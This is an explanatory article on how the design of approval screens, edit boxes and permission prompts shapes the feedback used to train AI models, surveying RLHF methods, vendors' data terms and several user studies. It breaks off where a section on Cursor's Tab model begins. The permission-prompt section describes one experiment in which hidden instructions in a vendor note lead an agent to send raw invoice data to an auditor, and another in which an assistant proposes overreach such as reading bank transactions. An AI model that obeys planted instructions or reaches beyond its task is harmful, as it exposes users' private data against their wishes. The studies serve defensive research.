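# How the Design of Approval Interfaces Shapes What AI Models Learn

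## How do approvals, edits and rejections become training data?

An approval interface is the screen or prompt on which a person accepts, edits, rejects or ignores what an AI system proposes. Email programs have one when they offer a ready-made reply. Coding assistants have one for suggested lines of code, another for changes to a file, and often a permission prompt that blocks a single action, such as deleting a folder, until the person allows it. Companies built most of these screens to save people time or prevent accidents. Some companies also record what people do there and use the records to train later models. The layout of the screen then affects the training data, which its designers may never have intended, because it determines what people see, how they can respond and what the company records.

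Deployment feedback consists of responses from people who use a system for their own purposes. They respond through controls that serve those purposes, such as a "Send" button that sends an email. Paid annotators produce a different kind of data because they judge outputs as a job, following written instructions, on a screen designed to produce training data.

### The training methods

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It writes by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. Training changes the weights, and fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. A training signal is any recorded number or text that developers use to change the weights.

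Three fine-tuning methods can take in people's responses, and they need different material. Supervised fine-tuning needs a target text. It raises the probability of each token in the target, given the tokens before it, so the model becomes more likely to write that text or something like it. Preference learning needs two outputs for the same request and a verdict on which is better, and it trains the model to favour the better one. Policy gradient methods need only a reward, a number that says how good an output was. The model writes many outputs, and the method makes those with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. In its simplest form the change to the weights $\theta$ is

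$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the output, $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward of comparable outputs. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The factor $(R-b)$ is outside the sum, so it multiplies every token's term equally, regardless of which tokens raised or lowered the reward.

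People cannot rate every output a model writes during training, so the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a second model to score them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they score the first model's outputs with the reward model and train the first model to score higher. A click can therefore affect the model's weights indirectly, by training a reward model that then scores outputs no person has seen.

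### From the screen to the weights

Four stages lie between a response and a changed weight, and interface design fixes a good part of the first three.

The reviewer may see a draft alone, a draft beside the message it answers, or a one-line summary of what a program is about to do. A reviewer who cannot see the original message cannot check a date against it, so their approval does not indicate whether the date is correct.

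The screen then limits which answers a person can give. Lambert's examples show how much the options vary. A demo from the Allen Institute for AI has thumbs up and thumbs down. Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets people declare a tie. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures, and its developers train on the user's choice. A rating scale with an even number of points rules out a tie, even when the person has no preference.

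Next, software logs the person's answer and converts it into a number or a target text. This step can discard a lot of information. Lambert recounts that in Anthropic's early RLHF work, annotators marked their preference between two responses on an eight-point scale. The researchers then reduced the marks to a binary signal for the reward model, so a slight preference for one response left the same training record as a strong one.

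*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes this conversion formally. An interface captures a measurement, a set of variables $m = v_1, \dots, v_k$ such as button presses, slider positions or sensor readings. The measurement depends on a "feedback state", which combines the states of the human (what they know, how tired they are), the interface (which information and interactions it offers) and the model. A further step translates the measurement into a form that can update a reward model. A log that keeps only the click omits the feedback state, even though a click is less informative when the person is exhausted or the screen hid half of the change.

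Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions, which they group as human-centred, interface-centred and model-centred. Earlier classifications were coarser. One common scheme divided feedback into explicit feedback, which a person gives on purpose, implicit feedback, such as facial expressions, and a vague "multi-modal" category for mixtures. Metz and colleagues criticise work on language models for using little beyond pairwise comparisons, which they consider a very limited way for people to express themselves. Approval interfaces collect a wider range of feedback, but mostly by accident.

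In the last stage, developers update the model, and the recorded feedback limits how they can do this. They can use an accepted output as a target text if they decide it is worth copying, but a bare rejection gives them no target text. An edit gives them both a target text and a preference pair (the edited version over the original).

### One email, four records

The data that enters the training set when a person reviews a draft depends on the approval interface. Suppose a person asks an assistant to confirm a delivery with a supplier, and an earlier message gives the agreed date as 14 May. The assistant writes a forty-word draft with the right name and order number and a suitable tone, but it gives the date as 15 May.

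| Screen and response | Training record | What the record wrongly implies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no button: the person rejects | Request, draft, reward of −1 | The whole draft was bad |
| Edit box: the person changes 15 to 14 and sends | Request, draft, final text | The person checked and wanted every word they left alone |
| Rejection with a reason: "wrong date" | Request, draft, −1, the two words | Nothing else was wrong, if the pipeline uses the words; the whole draft was bad, if it drops them |
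| No response: the person closes the draft and writes their own | Nothing, or "shown, no answer" | No draft existed, or, if software counts silence as a verdict, the person gave one |

With the button, the formula above makes the name and the order number less likely along with the date. The model can still learn what matters, though slowly, because across thousands of emails, drafts with the right name will be accepted more often than drafts with the wrong one, and the errors average out. This works only if people reject wrong dates more often than right ones, and they may not. A busy person may well accept the draft, paste it into another window and fix the date there. The record then reads "request, draft, +1", and the training run rewards the wrong date, 15 May.

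The edit is far more informative, since comparing the two texts shows which single word was wrong. If the log includes the earlier message, the edit teaches the model to look up the date. But if the log omits that message, or if the right date was only in the person's calendar, the model cannot work out 14 May from the request. Supervised fine-tuning on that record then trains it to state a date it has no basis for.

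In a written reason, the reviewer explains what is wrong with the draft, but the three training methods take numbers, pairs or target texts. A person or another model has to convert a comment such as "wrong date" into one of these, for instance by rewriting the draft to fit the comment. Otherwise, the comment adds nothing to what the button records. Silence is the least informative of the four records, because the draft may have been useless or the reviewer may have been interrupted.

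### A response as a choice

The four records look like different kinds of thing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover all the responses behind them. Their subject was robots that must work out what people want, expressed as a reward function $r$, from what people do. They treat a response $c$ as a choice from a choice set $\mathcal{C}$, the responses the person could have given. A "grounding function" $\psi$ maps each response to the behaviour it stands for. In the simpler version of the model, the probability of the response is

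$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

People usually pick the better option but not always, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they do. If two options are worth 1 and 0, a person picks the better one half the time at $\beta = 0$, about 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and about 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$. The learner uses the formula with Bayes' rule to raise the probability of reward functions that would have made the observed response likely and lower the probability of the others.

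The denominator of the choice probability includes every option in the choice set, so a response is evidence only about the chosen option relative to the others. Lambert makes the same point about annotators' data, where the "chosen" answer is often not correct, just better than the alternatives shown with it.

This framework allows two readings of an edit. In the cautious one, which Jeon and colleagues call improvement, the choice set holds only the original and the improved version, so the edited email shows only that 14 May is better than 15 May. In the other, correction, the choice set holds every change the person could have made, so the edit also shows that no other change would have been better. For an email, that much stronger conclusion is warranted only if the person read the rest with care and would have bothered to fix any other mistakes.

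Refusing a permission prompt resembles another of the paper's cases, in which a person can switch a robot off or do nothing. Switching it off stands for "what the robot has done so far, followed by standing still", and doing nothing stands for the path the robot was about to take. If the person switches it off, the learner can infer that the person prefers the first to the second, but not what the person would have liked instead.

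A person who writes a comment chooses it from among the things they could have said. A robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

Thumbs up and thumbs down are the trickiest feedback to interpret. The naive approach gives the learner +1 or −1 as the output's score. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it performed relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret +1 as a choice of what the robot did and −1 as a choice of what the person expected it to do. On this account, someone who rejects an email is comparing the draft with a correct email they have in mind, but the log records only the draft. The same draft could therefore get a thumbs up from someone new to the tool and a thumbs down from someone used to better drafts.

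When a screen offers more than one type of response, the person's choice of type, which Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice, is also evidence. Rejecting the email when an edit box was available implies that the draft was not worth fixing, but rejecting it when there was only a button does not. Both rejections are recorded as −1, so the record doesn't show this difference.

### When the learner assumes the wrong choice set

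A robot that learns people's preferences by watching their choices has to guess what else they could have chosen, and it may guess wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they don't notice the cheaper, fuller packet in dull packaging next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

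A numerical version of the email example illustrates the same failure. Suppose the screen has only "Send" and "Discard", and the person sends the draft with the wrong date, planning to correct it by phone. The learner wrongly assumes that the screen also had an "Edit" button. It initially considers two hypotheses equally likely. If dates matter to this person, a corrected email is worth 3, the uncorrected draft 1 and no email 0. If dates do not matter, the corrected email and the draft are both worth 1, and no email is worth 0. Let $\beta = 1$.

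| Choice set the learner uses | Probability of "Send" if dates matter | Probability of "Send" if they do not | Resulting belief that dates do not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send, Discard (true) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 50% |
| Send, Discard, Edit (assumed) | 0.11 | 0.42 | 79% |

If the learner knows which options the person actually had, the click provides no evidence about dates, and its estimate stays at 50%. If it assumes the wrong options, its estimate rises to 79% after one click and 99.5% after four, treating the clicks as independent, so more data makes the error worse. The person did care about the date, but the interface didn't have the button they would have used.

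Some errors in the choice set do more harm than others. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrates routes across four small grid worlds containing lava, and a learner that infers from the routes how much the person minds lava and delay. They gave the learner a wrong choice set in five different ways, with 24 runs for each, and measured regret, which is the true reward lost compared with a learner that had the right choice set.

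As long as the best route was among those the person could have shown, mean regret stayed close to zero, whether the learner's assumed set was too small (0.04), too large (−0.04) or only partly overlapping (−0.001). For the too-small and too-large cases, the paper also proves that the errors cancel on average, provided that each mistake is as likely as its mirror image and the person would pick the same route from either set. Regret rose when the best route was missing from the person's options but the learner believed it was there, as with the missing edit button. If the assumed set contained all the person's real options plus extras, mean regret was 0.228. If it also left out some of the real ones, mean regret was 2.059, and the worst run reached 24.7. In that case, the person's choice can be the worst item in the learner's assumed set. One simulated person, who had only two bad routes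 available, picked the one with slightly less lava, and the learner concluded that this person liked lava and long routes.

These are toy worlds with randomly drawn choice sets, and the numbers will not carry over to email. The median regret was zero in all five classes, so most mistakes did no harm, and a few very harmful ones produced the high average. A fifth grid world tested a more realistic bias, in which the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal and so overlooked a route that avoided the lava altogether. The learner treated that route as one the person had considered and rejected, and regret was 0.666.

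Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should assume too large a choice set, since that makes the worst class of error less likely. The email example shows the drawback of that advice when the real options were few. But a company that runs an approval interface can know more about people's options than a robot in a supermarket can. Because it built the screen, it can record exactly which buttons each person had, though it cannot tell which ones they noticed.

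### Why the signal is hidden

People who design approval screens are usually thinking about usability, such as whether users can find the button or might delete a folder by mistake. Removing the edit box from a crowded phone screen is reasonable on those grounds, but it changes the options users have every time they respond after that. Neither the user nor an engineer who opens a file of requests, drafts and plus or minus ones a year later sees any sign of this. In this sense the interface is a hidden part of the training signal, because it changes what the data mean but isn't recorded in them.

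Lambert calls the design of interfaces for collecting preferences "more of an art than a science", because nobody has properly studied how subtle changes to them affect the way people interact with a model. For example, people may think a model is less intelligent if it answers too fast, even though they want their answer sooner. He also notes that developers may use indirect signals, such as the time someone spends on a page, a closed tab or a repeated question, without asking how measuring them interacts with the setting. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

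### What vendors' terms allow

The published terms of four companies give some idea of which responses can end up in training, though a company's actual practice may differ from what its terms allow.

GitHub's policy is the most specific. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has reserved the right to train on interaction data from the individual plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless the user opts out. This data can include outputs that the user accepted or modified, thumbs up and down, navigation patterns, and interactions with features such as chat and inline suggestions. Business and enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains that the company does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but that prompts and suggestions generated while someone works in one can count as interaction data. GitHub justifies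 the change by saying that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages after it trained on interactions of Microsoft employees, though acceptance rates do not measure whether the code was better.

According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI, too, may train on individual users' content unless they opt out. This covers content from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding agent. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business products or the API, the service through which developers call its models. If someone who has opted out gives a response a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation around it.

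In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to give users of the Free, Pro and Max plans a setting that allows training on their data, including sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Anthropic presents the setting as a choice, but on 2 December 2026 AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which compares vendors' terms, listed Claude among the tools that train by default. Under separate rules for ratings, when a consumer clicks the thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). Anthropic does not train on commercial accounts by default, but it may use their chats and coding sessions if the customer reports feedback through the thumbs button or otherwise agrees.

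At both companies, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels an output and can also add the conversation to the training set when it would otherwise have been left out. When data sharing is off, the conversations added this way are the ones users felt strongly enough to rate.

Not all ratings become training data. Claude Code sometimes asks users how the session is going. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, this is a product satisfaction survey, and Anthropic does not train on the answers, even if the user then agrees to upload the transcript.

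A single setting in the coding editor Cursor, "Privacy Mode", prevents all training on customers' data. When it is off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows training on prompts, code snippets, "editor actions" and "other code data and actions". Teams have Privacy Mode on by default, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data* help page. Those terms use the product's old name. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026.

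None of the four companies says in these documents that it trains on clicks on permission prompts, and none rules it out for accounts that share their data. Cursor's "other code data and actions" is broad enough to include these clicks, as is GitHub's "interactions with Copilot features". Anthropic and OpenAI refer to chats, coding sessions and content. Even without a log of the click, a session transcript could reveal a refusal if it shows that the agent proposed a command, the command never ran and the agent then tried something else.

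## Does the interface change people's verdict on the same output?

When researchers show people similar outputs on different interfaces, the verdicts change, in some cases enough to turn a positive average reward into a negative one. It therefore matters that logs leave the interface out.

The evidence on how much such a change in verdicts affects a trained model is older and more limited. The two newest experiments, both on permission prompts for AI agents, recorded verdicts but did not train a model. Five others also trained models, but these were translation systems from 2018 and 2020, a small chatbot from 2023, and simulated vehicles and robots.

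### What the reviewer sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four permission prompts. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an external auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the request itself looks fine, even though the agent made the file by copying data the user had told it not to send.

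The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on benign actions and six on unsafe ones, for a total of 960.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Benign actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
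| Details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

The last screen shows a quote of the user's instruction at the top. Just above the buttons is a note that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. A careful reader could work out both facts from the log on the third screen.

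Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions on both screens. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and call it exploratory.

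They also didn't train a model, but their counts allow a calculation that is not in their paper. If a developer logs each approval as a reward of +1 and each rejection as −1, an action that people approve with probability $a$ receives an average reward of $2a-1$.

| Screen | Average reward, unsafe | Average reward, benign | Approval gap (points) | Unsafe share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
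| Short description | +0.10 | +0.83 | 36.7 | 37.5% |
| Exact details | −0.13 | +0.80 | 46.7 | 32.5% |
| Instruction and log | −0.35 | +0.75 | 55.0 | 27.1% |
| Organised by consequence | −0.52 | +0.72 | 61.7 | 22.0% |

With the short description, unsafe actions earn a positive reward on average, so a method that used raw rewards would make them more likely. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline fixes this, and Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, suggest doing so for logged feedback. What then matters is the approval gap $g$ between benign and unsafe actions. If a share $q$ of all actions is unsafe, an unsafe action's average reward relative to the baseline is

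$$-2(1-q)\,g$$

When half of the actions are unsafe, as in the experiment, this is −0.37 on the first screen and −0.62 on the last. The push against unsafe actions is about 1.7 times as strong on the last screen, and that ratio is the same for any $q$ as long as the approval rates don't change.

These results might not hold for real agents, which propose unsafe actions far less than half the time. Reviewers who seldom see an unsafe action may stop looking for them. Still, the comparison suggests that the short description uses reviewers' time less efficiently than the fullest screen. It would need about three times as many decisions to separate unsafe from benign actions equally well, and each decision takes half as long, so reviewers would spend about 1.5 times as long in total.

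Supervised fine-tuning has no baseline to correct for lenient reviewers. If the developer used approved actions as examples to copy, 37.5% of the examples from the first screen would be unsafe, compared with 22.0% from the last. The last screen, which was fuller, also produced more rejections (108, compared with 64), but each rejection was no more trustworthy, since about 84% of the rejected actions were unsafe on both screens.

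### When the person decides

Permission systems also differ in when they ask people to decide. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The analysis covered 113 people from outside the software industry, who all supervised an assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

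One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For another 44, an AI model let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Any prompt that appeared described the action in the same words for everyone.

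The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt, and the overreach got through because people approved it when asked. The rule-writers approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 46.1% in the group with AI review and 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. They had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. For example, 17 of 23 rule-writers approved reading private messages, compared with 12 of 34 people who decided on every action.

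If an approval counts as +1 and a rejection as −1, the same seven actions would earn an average reward of −0.19 from people who decided on everything and +0.34 from people who had written rules.

Part of that difference comes from who saw the prompts. Someone who chose "never" for private information got no prompt about private messages, so the people who did get one were probably more permissive. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because the rule-writers still let through 60.4% of overreach when every automatic block is counted as a refusal and every automatic permission as an approval. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the other groups had filled up, but among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the difference was larger, at 25.0 points. The groups differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show why the rule-writers were more lenient.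 It also put nobody's real money or messages at stake.

It is also debatable how many of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not call for it, but the user might not object to such an action. Of the 34 people who decided on everything, 30 agreed to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. A reward of +1 for that call may accurately reflect what the person wanted, even if the task did not call for it.

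A log of clicks would also omit refusals made through written rules. The "never" rules automatically blocked 31 overreach actions, and these were the firmest refusals in the experiment.

### Scores or comparisons

Researchers who train on human feedback have long disagreed about whether to ask people to score an output or choose between two. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a study of 360 people who used six rating and ranking interfaces, treats measuring preferences as primarily an interface design problem and only secondarily a modelling problem.

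*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reports an early test in machine translation. It used 800 translations of sentences from TED talks, two for each of 400 German originals. Sixteen students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others saw them in pairs and picked the better one or said they had no preference.

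The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, as many researchers assume, but they agreed with each other about as much either way. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Ratings can also be corrected for harsh and lenient raters, which raised their alpha to 0.28. People who judged the same item twice were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few raters the difference could be chance.

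A later summary of this work by Kreutzer and colleagues gives higher agreement for ratings (0.51) than for choices (0.39), but these figures include only the most self-consistent people, eight of the 16 raters and five of the 14 choosers.

The 2018 study then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to improve a translation system. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with choices. Both gains are small compared with training on human translations, which could add up to 7 points. Simulated feedback, calculated from reference translations, gave almost the same results (28.2 and 27.8). The advantage of ratings therefore probably has little to do with how people judge, and more to do with a score giving the reward model more information than a choice or being easier to learn from.

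In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human ratings from 1 to 7 for answers by Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and separately collected choices between pairs of the same answers. To compare the two formats, they counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as preferred and equal ratings as a tie. Over 500 comparisons, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time. In one example, people who compared the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the denser one down for being dense.

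Ratings and choices favored opposite answers in only 14.2% of comparisons, so Bansal and colleagues go too far when they conclude that about 60% of the feedback can contradict itself depending on the format. In most of the mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other did not. People also disagree when they use the same format. When the researchers compared a fourth annotator's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half a point given whenever only one side called a tie. The paper does not apply this rule to ratings versus choices, but doing so gives about 63% agreement. Ordinary disagreement between annotators could therefore account for most of the effect.

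The more useful result comes from their training experiment, in which each feedback format did better in the test that matched it. They trained reward models on each format, using feedback from GPT-3.5 because they had too little from people, and used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. Human judges then compared the picks with answers from DaVinci-003, a stronger model. The judges preferred Alpaca's answer 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When judges scored each answer separately instead, the gains were 5.0 points for ratings and 4.3 for choices. These models are long obsolete, but the same problem would affect any company that collects training data on one kind of screen and measures improvement on the same kind.

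### Marking errors or correcting them

Giving people an edit box can change their verdicts far more than switching between scores and comparisons. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten native German speakers, most of them translation students, to review machine translations of English TED talks. Each person rewrote whatever was wrong in 100 sentences and only highlighted the wrong words in another 100.

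People left 26.2% of sentences untouched in highlighting mode but only 0.29%, or three out of more than a thousand, in correction mode. The two modes covered different parts of the same talks, though the translations scored about equally well on automatic measures of quality. Everyone did the corrections first, so practice or tiredness may have played some part, but neither is likely to explain a ninetyfold difference.

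If an interface counts an untouched output as an approval, the same translation system would get an approval rate of about 26% in one mode and close to zero in the other.

Some of the extra corrections were what Kreutzer and colleagues call over-editing, in which people rewrote translations that were already accurate and fluent. In translating "It was a thick forest" into German, the system chose the wrong word for "thick". The editor fixed that word but also replaced "Es war" ("It was") with the wordier "Es handelte sich um", which didn't change the meaning. Highlighting gives people less scope for over-editing, but they can't highlight a missing word or show that words are in the wrong order.

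People who corrected sentences also overlooked real errors. For example, the system had turned "cadnano", the name of a piece of software, into "Caboano", and the wrong name remained in the corrected text. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, in which an editor fixing more obvious problems misses a nearby mistake in meaning that reads smoothly. This is direct evidence against treating an edit as approval of every word the person left alone.

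Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as highlighting its errors, but people agreed more about how much of a sentence was wrong when they corrected it (alpha of 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for highlights). Part of what they agreed on, though, was changing things that were fine.

The researchers fine-tuned the translation system on about a thousand corrected sentences and, separately, on about a thousand highlighted ones. Despite the differences in the data, the results were nearly identical. The edit rate, which measures how many changes a translation needs to match a human reference, fell from 58.6 to 57.4 in both cases. Human judges rated 65.2% of the new translations at least as good as the old ones after training on corrections, and 64% after training on highlights. The highlights carried information, since highlighting words at random lowered the edit rate only to 58.1.

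The test limits what can be concluded from the similar scores. A model that has learned to over-edit produces wordings further from the reference, and most automatic measures penalise that even when the wording is good. The gains were also so small that a modest difference could have gone undetected. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that a large change in verdicts will produce a large change in the model, particularly when the training method can use the details of each response and not just whether there was one.

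### The wording of the question

Asking a slightly different question in the interface can also change people's verdict. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses one point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules first, so the researchers knew what everyone was supposed to value. The researchers then showed them pairs of short clips and asked which was better.

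A learning algorithm needs a model of how people answer. The usual model has the form of Jeon and colleagues' choice formula, where the choice set is the two clips, $\beta = 1$, and each clip's reward is a score $s$. In the "partial return" version, $s$ is the number of points the vehicle earns during the clip. In the "regret" version, $s$ is minus the number of points it loses compared with the best possible play.

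The two versions can predict opposite preferences. Suppose that in clip 1 the vehicle takes three steps away from the goal and picks up three coins, while in clip 2 it takes three steps towards the goal and finds none. Clip 1 earns 0 points and clip 2 earns −3, so partial return predicts that 95% of people prefer clip 1. But the vehicle in clip 1 must now make six more moves to reach the goal than the one in clip 2. Overall, it has wasted three points and the vehicle in clip 2 has wasted none, so regret predicts that 95% prefer clip 2. If people answer based on regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it will infer that people dislike coins.

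The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?", a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, the question about outcomes moved answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making moved them towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a question designed to favour a third model of preferences, but it shifted people significantly towards regret instead.

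Stronger interventions had stronger effects. Displaying each clip's score beside it changed people's answers in the intended direction for both models, in groups of about 40. Teaching people to calculate the score themselves did the same, in groups of ten. But teaching people to follow regret in one game had no measurable effect on their answers in another, possibly because the effort had tired them.

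Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then learned reward functions from the answers and checked how often these led the vehicle to play almost perfectly. Both reworded questions led to near-perfect play more often than the neutral one. The exception was the people who had learned to add up points. They followed the partial-return model closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers were worse than those from untrained people. Making answers more consistent with the algorithm's assumptions does not guarantee that it learns more from them.

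No language model took part in this experiment, and the researchers note that the differences between these models of preference mostly vanish for single replies. They expect the method to be more useful for long tasks. When an agent asks "Approve?" after 20 steps, the reviewer has to decide whether the question is about the result so far or the quality of the agent's decisions.

### One pair at a time, or whole groups

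In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how an interface change affected a trained system's behaviour. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. They used two interfaces, in varying order, and gave 21 minutes of feedback with each. In one, they watched two video clips and chose the better one. The other displayed all the robot's recent attempts in a circular chart, with similar ones close together, and let people compare one group of clips with another. The software turned each group comparison into several pairwise preferences.

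With the group interface, people produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time than with the pairwise interface, and a slightly smaller share were wrong (10.8% against 12.8%). The robots they trained with it earned an average reward of 1043, compared with 648 for the pairwise interface. The group interface produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions, but the researchers do not claim statistical significance with ten participants. Participants also found it more tiring, and the person who trained the best robot called the pairwise version quicker and less demanding.

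Each robot's behaviour depended on the feedback it had already received, so this study did not compare verdicts on identical outputs. The interface changed how many judgements people gave, how accurate those judgements were and which clips people chose to judge. To separate these effects, the researchers ran simulations in which software replaced the human and every interface supplied the same number of preferences. Group comparisons picked by an algorithm did worse than ordinary pairs. Those picked by the simulated human did best, but their lead over ordinary pairs was not statistically significant. The simulated human picked groups using the true rewards, which real people cannot see, so this result is an optimistic estimate of how much choosing the groups can help.

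The chart works best with fewer than 200 clips at a time, and Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that it would scale to the range of things a language model can write. For text, *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes an interface called DxHF, which splits two long answers into claims and highlights the differences so that people can compare the answers claim by claim.

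## What does a model learn from a yes-or-no button?

Few people who use an AI product ever compare two outputs or rate one on a seven-point scale. Most see a single suggestion and accept or reject it. If a developer uses that choice as a reward in training, one rejection makes every word of the draft less likely, as it did with the correct name and order number in the misdated email.

### One number for every word

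In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), a model turned a question into a database query that read from a table called "telefone", which did not exist. The reference answer used a table called "phone". Only one word was wrong, but standard training spreads the penalty over the whole query. Acceptances cause the opposite error. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if a reply contains a correct answer and an unsupported explanation, a positive reward reinforces both.

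These errors average out over many responses, but the number needed depends on how much each word affects the verdict. Suppose an email assistant gets the supplier's name right in 90% of drafts and the date right in 50%, independently, and people accept only drafts with both right. They accept 45% of drafts, so with rewards of +1 and −1 the average is −0.10. Measured against that average, each acceptance counts as +1.10 and each rejection as −0.90. People accept 90% of drafts with the right date, so the right date gets an average push of +0.90. They accept only half of the drafts with the right name, because the date is often wrong, so the right name gets an average push of only +0.10. It would take about 400 drafts with the right name for that push to stand out from the noise (two standard errors above zero), compared with a handful of drafts with the right date for the date's push.

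Several methods from 2026 try to divide the credit better. *S2T-RLHF* splits the reward for an output among its sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* uses a reward model to estimate which tokens' updates would raise the reward most. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* runs the model over its own output twice, with and without the information used to check that output, and assigns most of the credit or blame to the tokens whose predictions change most. An older method, described in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), generates several new endings from points partway through an output and scores each one.

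All of these need a reward model, a reference answer or an automatic scorer that can judge many new outputs. A developer who has only clicks can train a reward model on them, but that model has to learn which words mattered from the same whole-output labels.

The problem is less serious when outputs are short. That is one reason code suggestions, which are often a line or less, suit binary feedback better than emails do.

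### Cursor's 25% threshold

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject.

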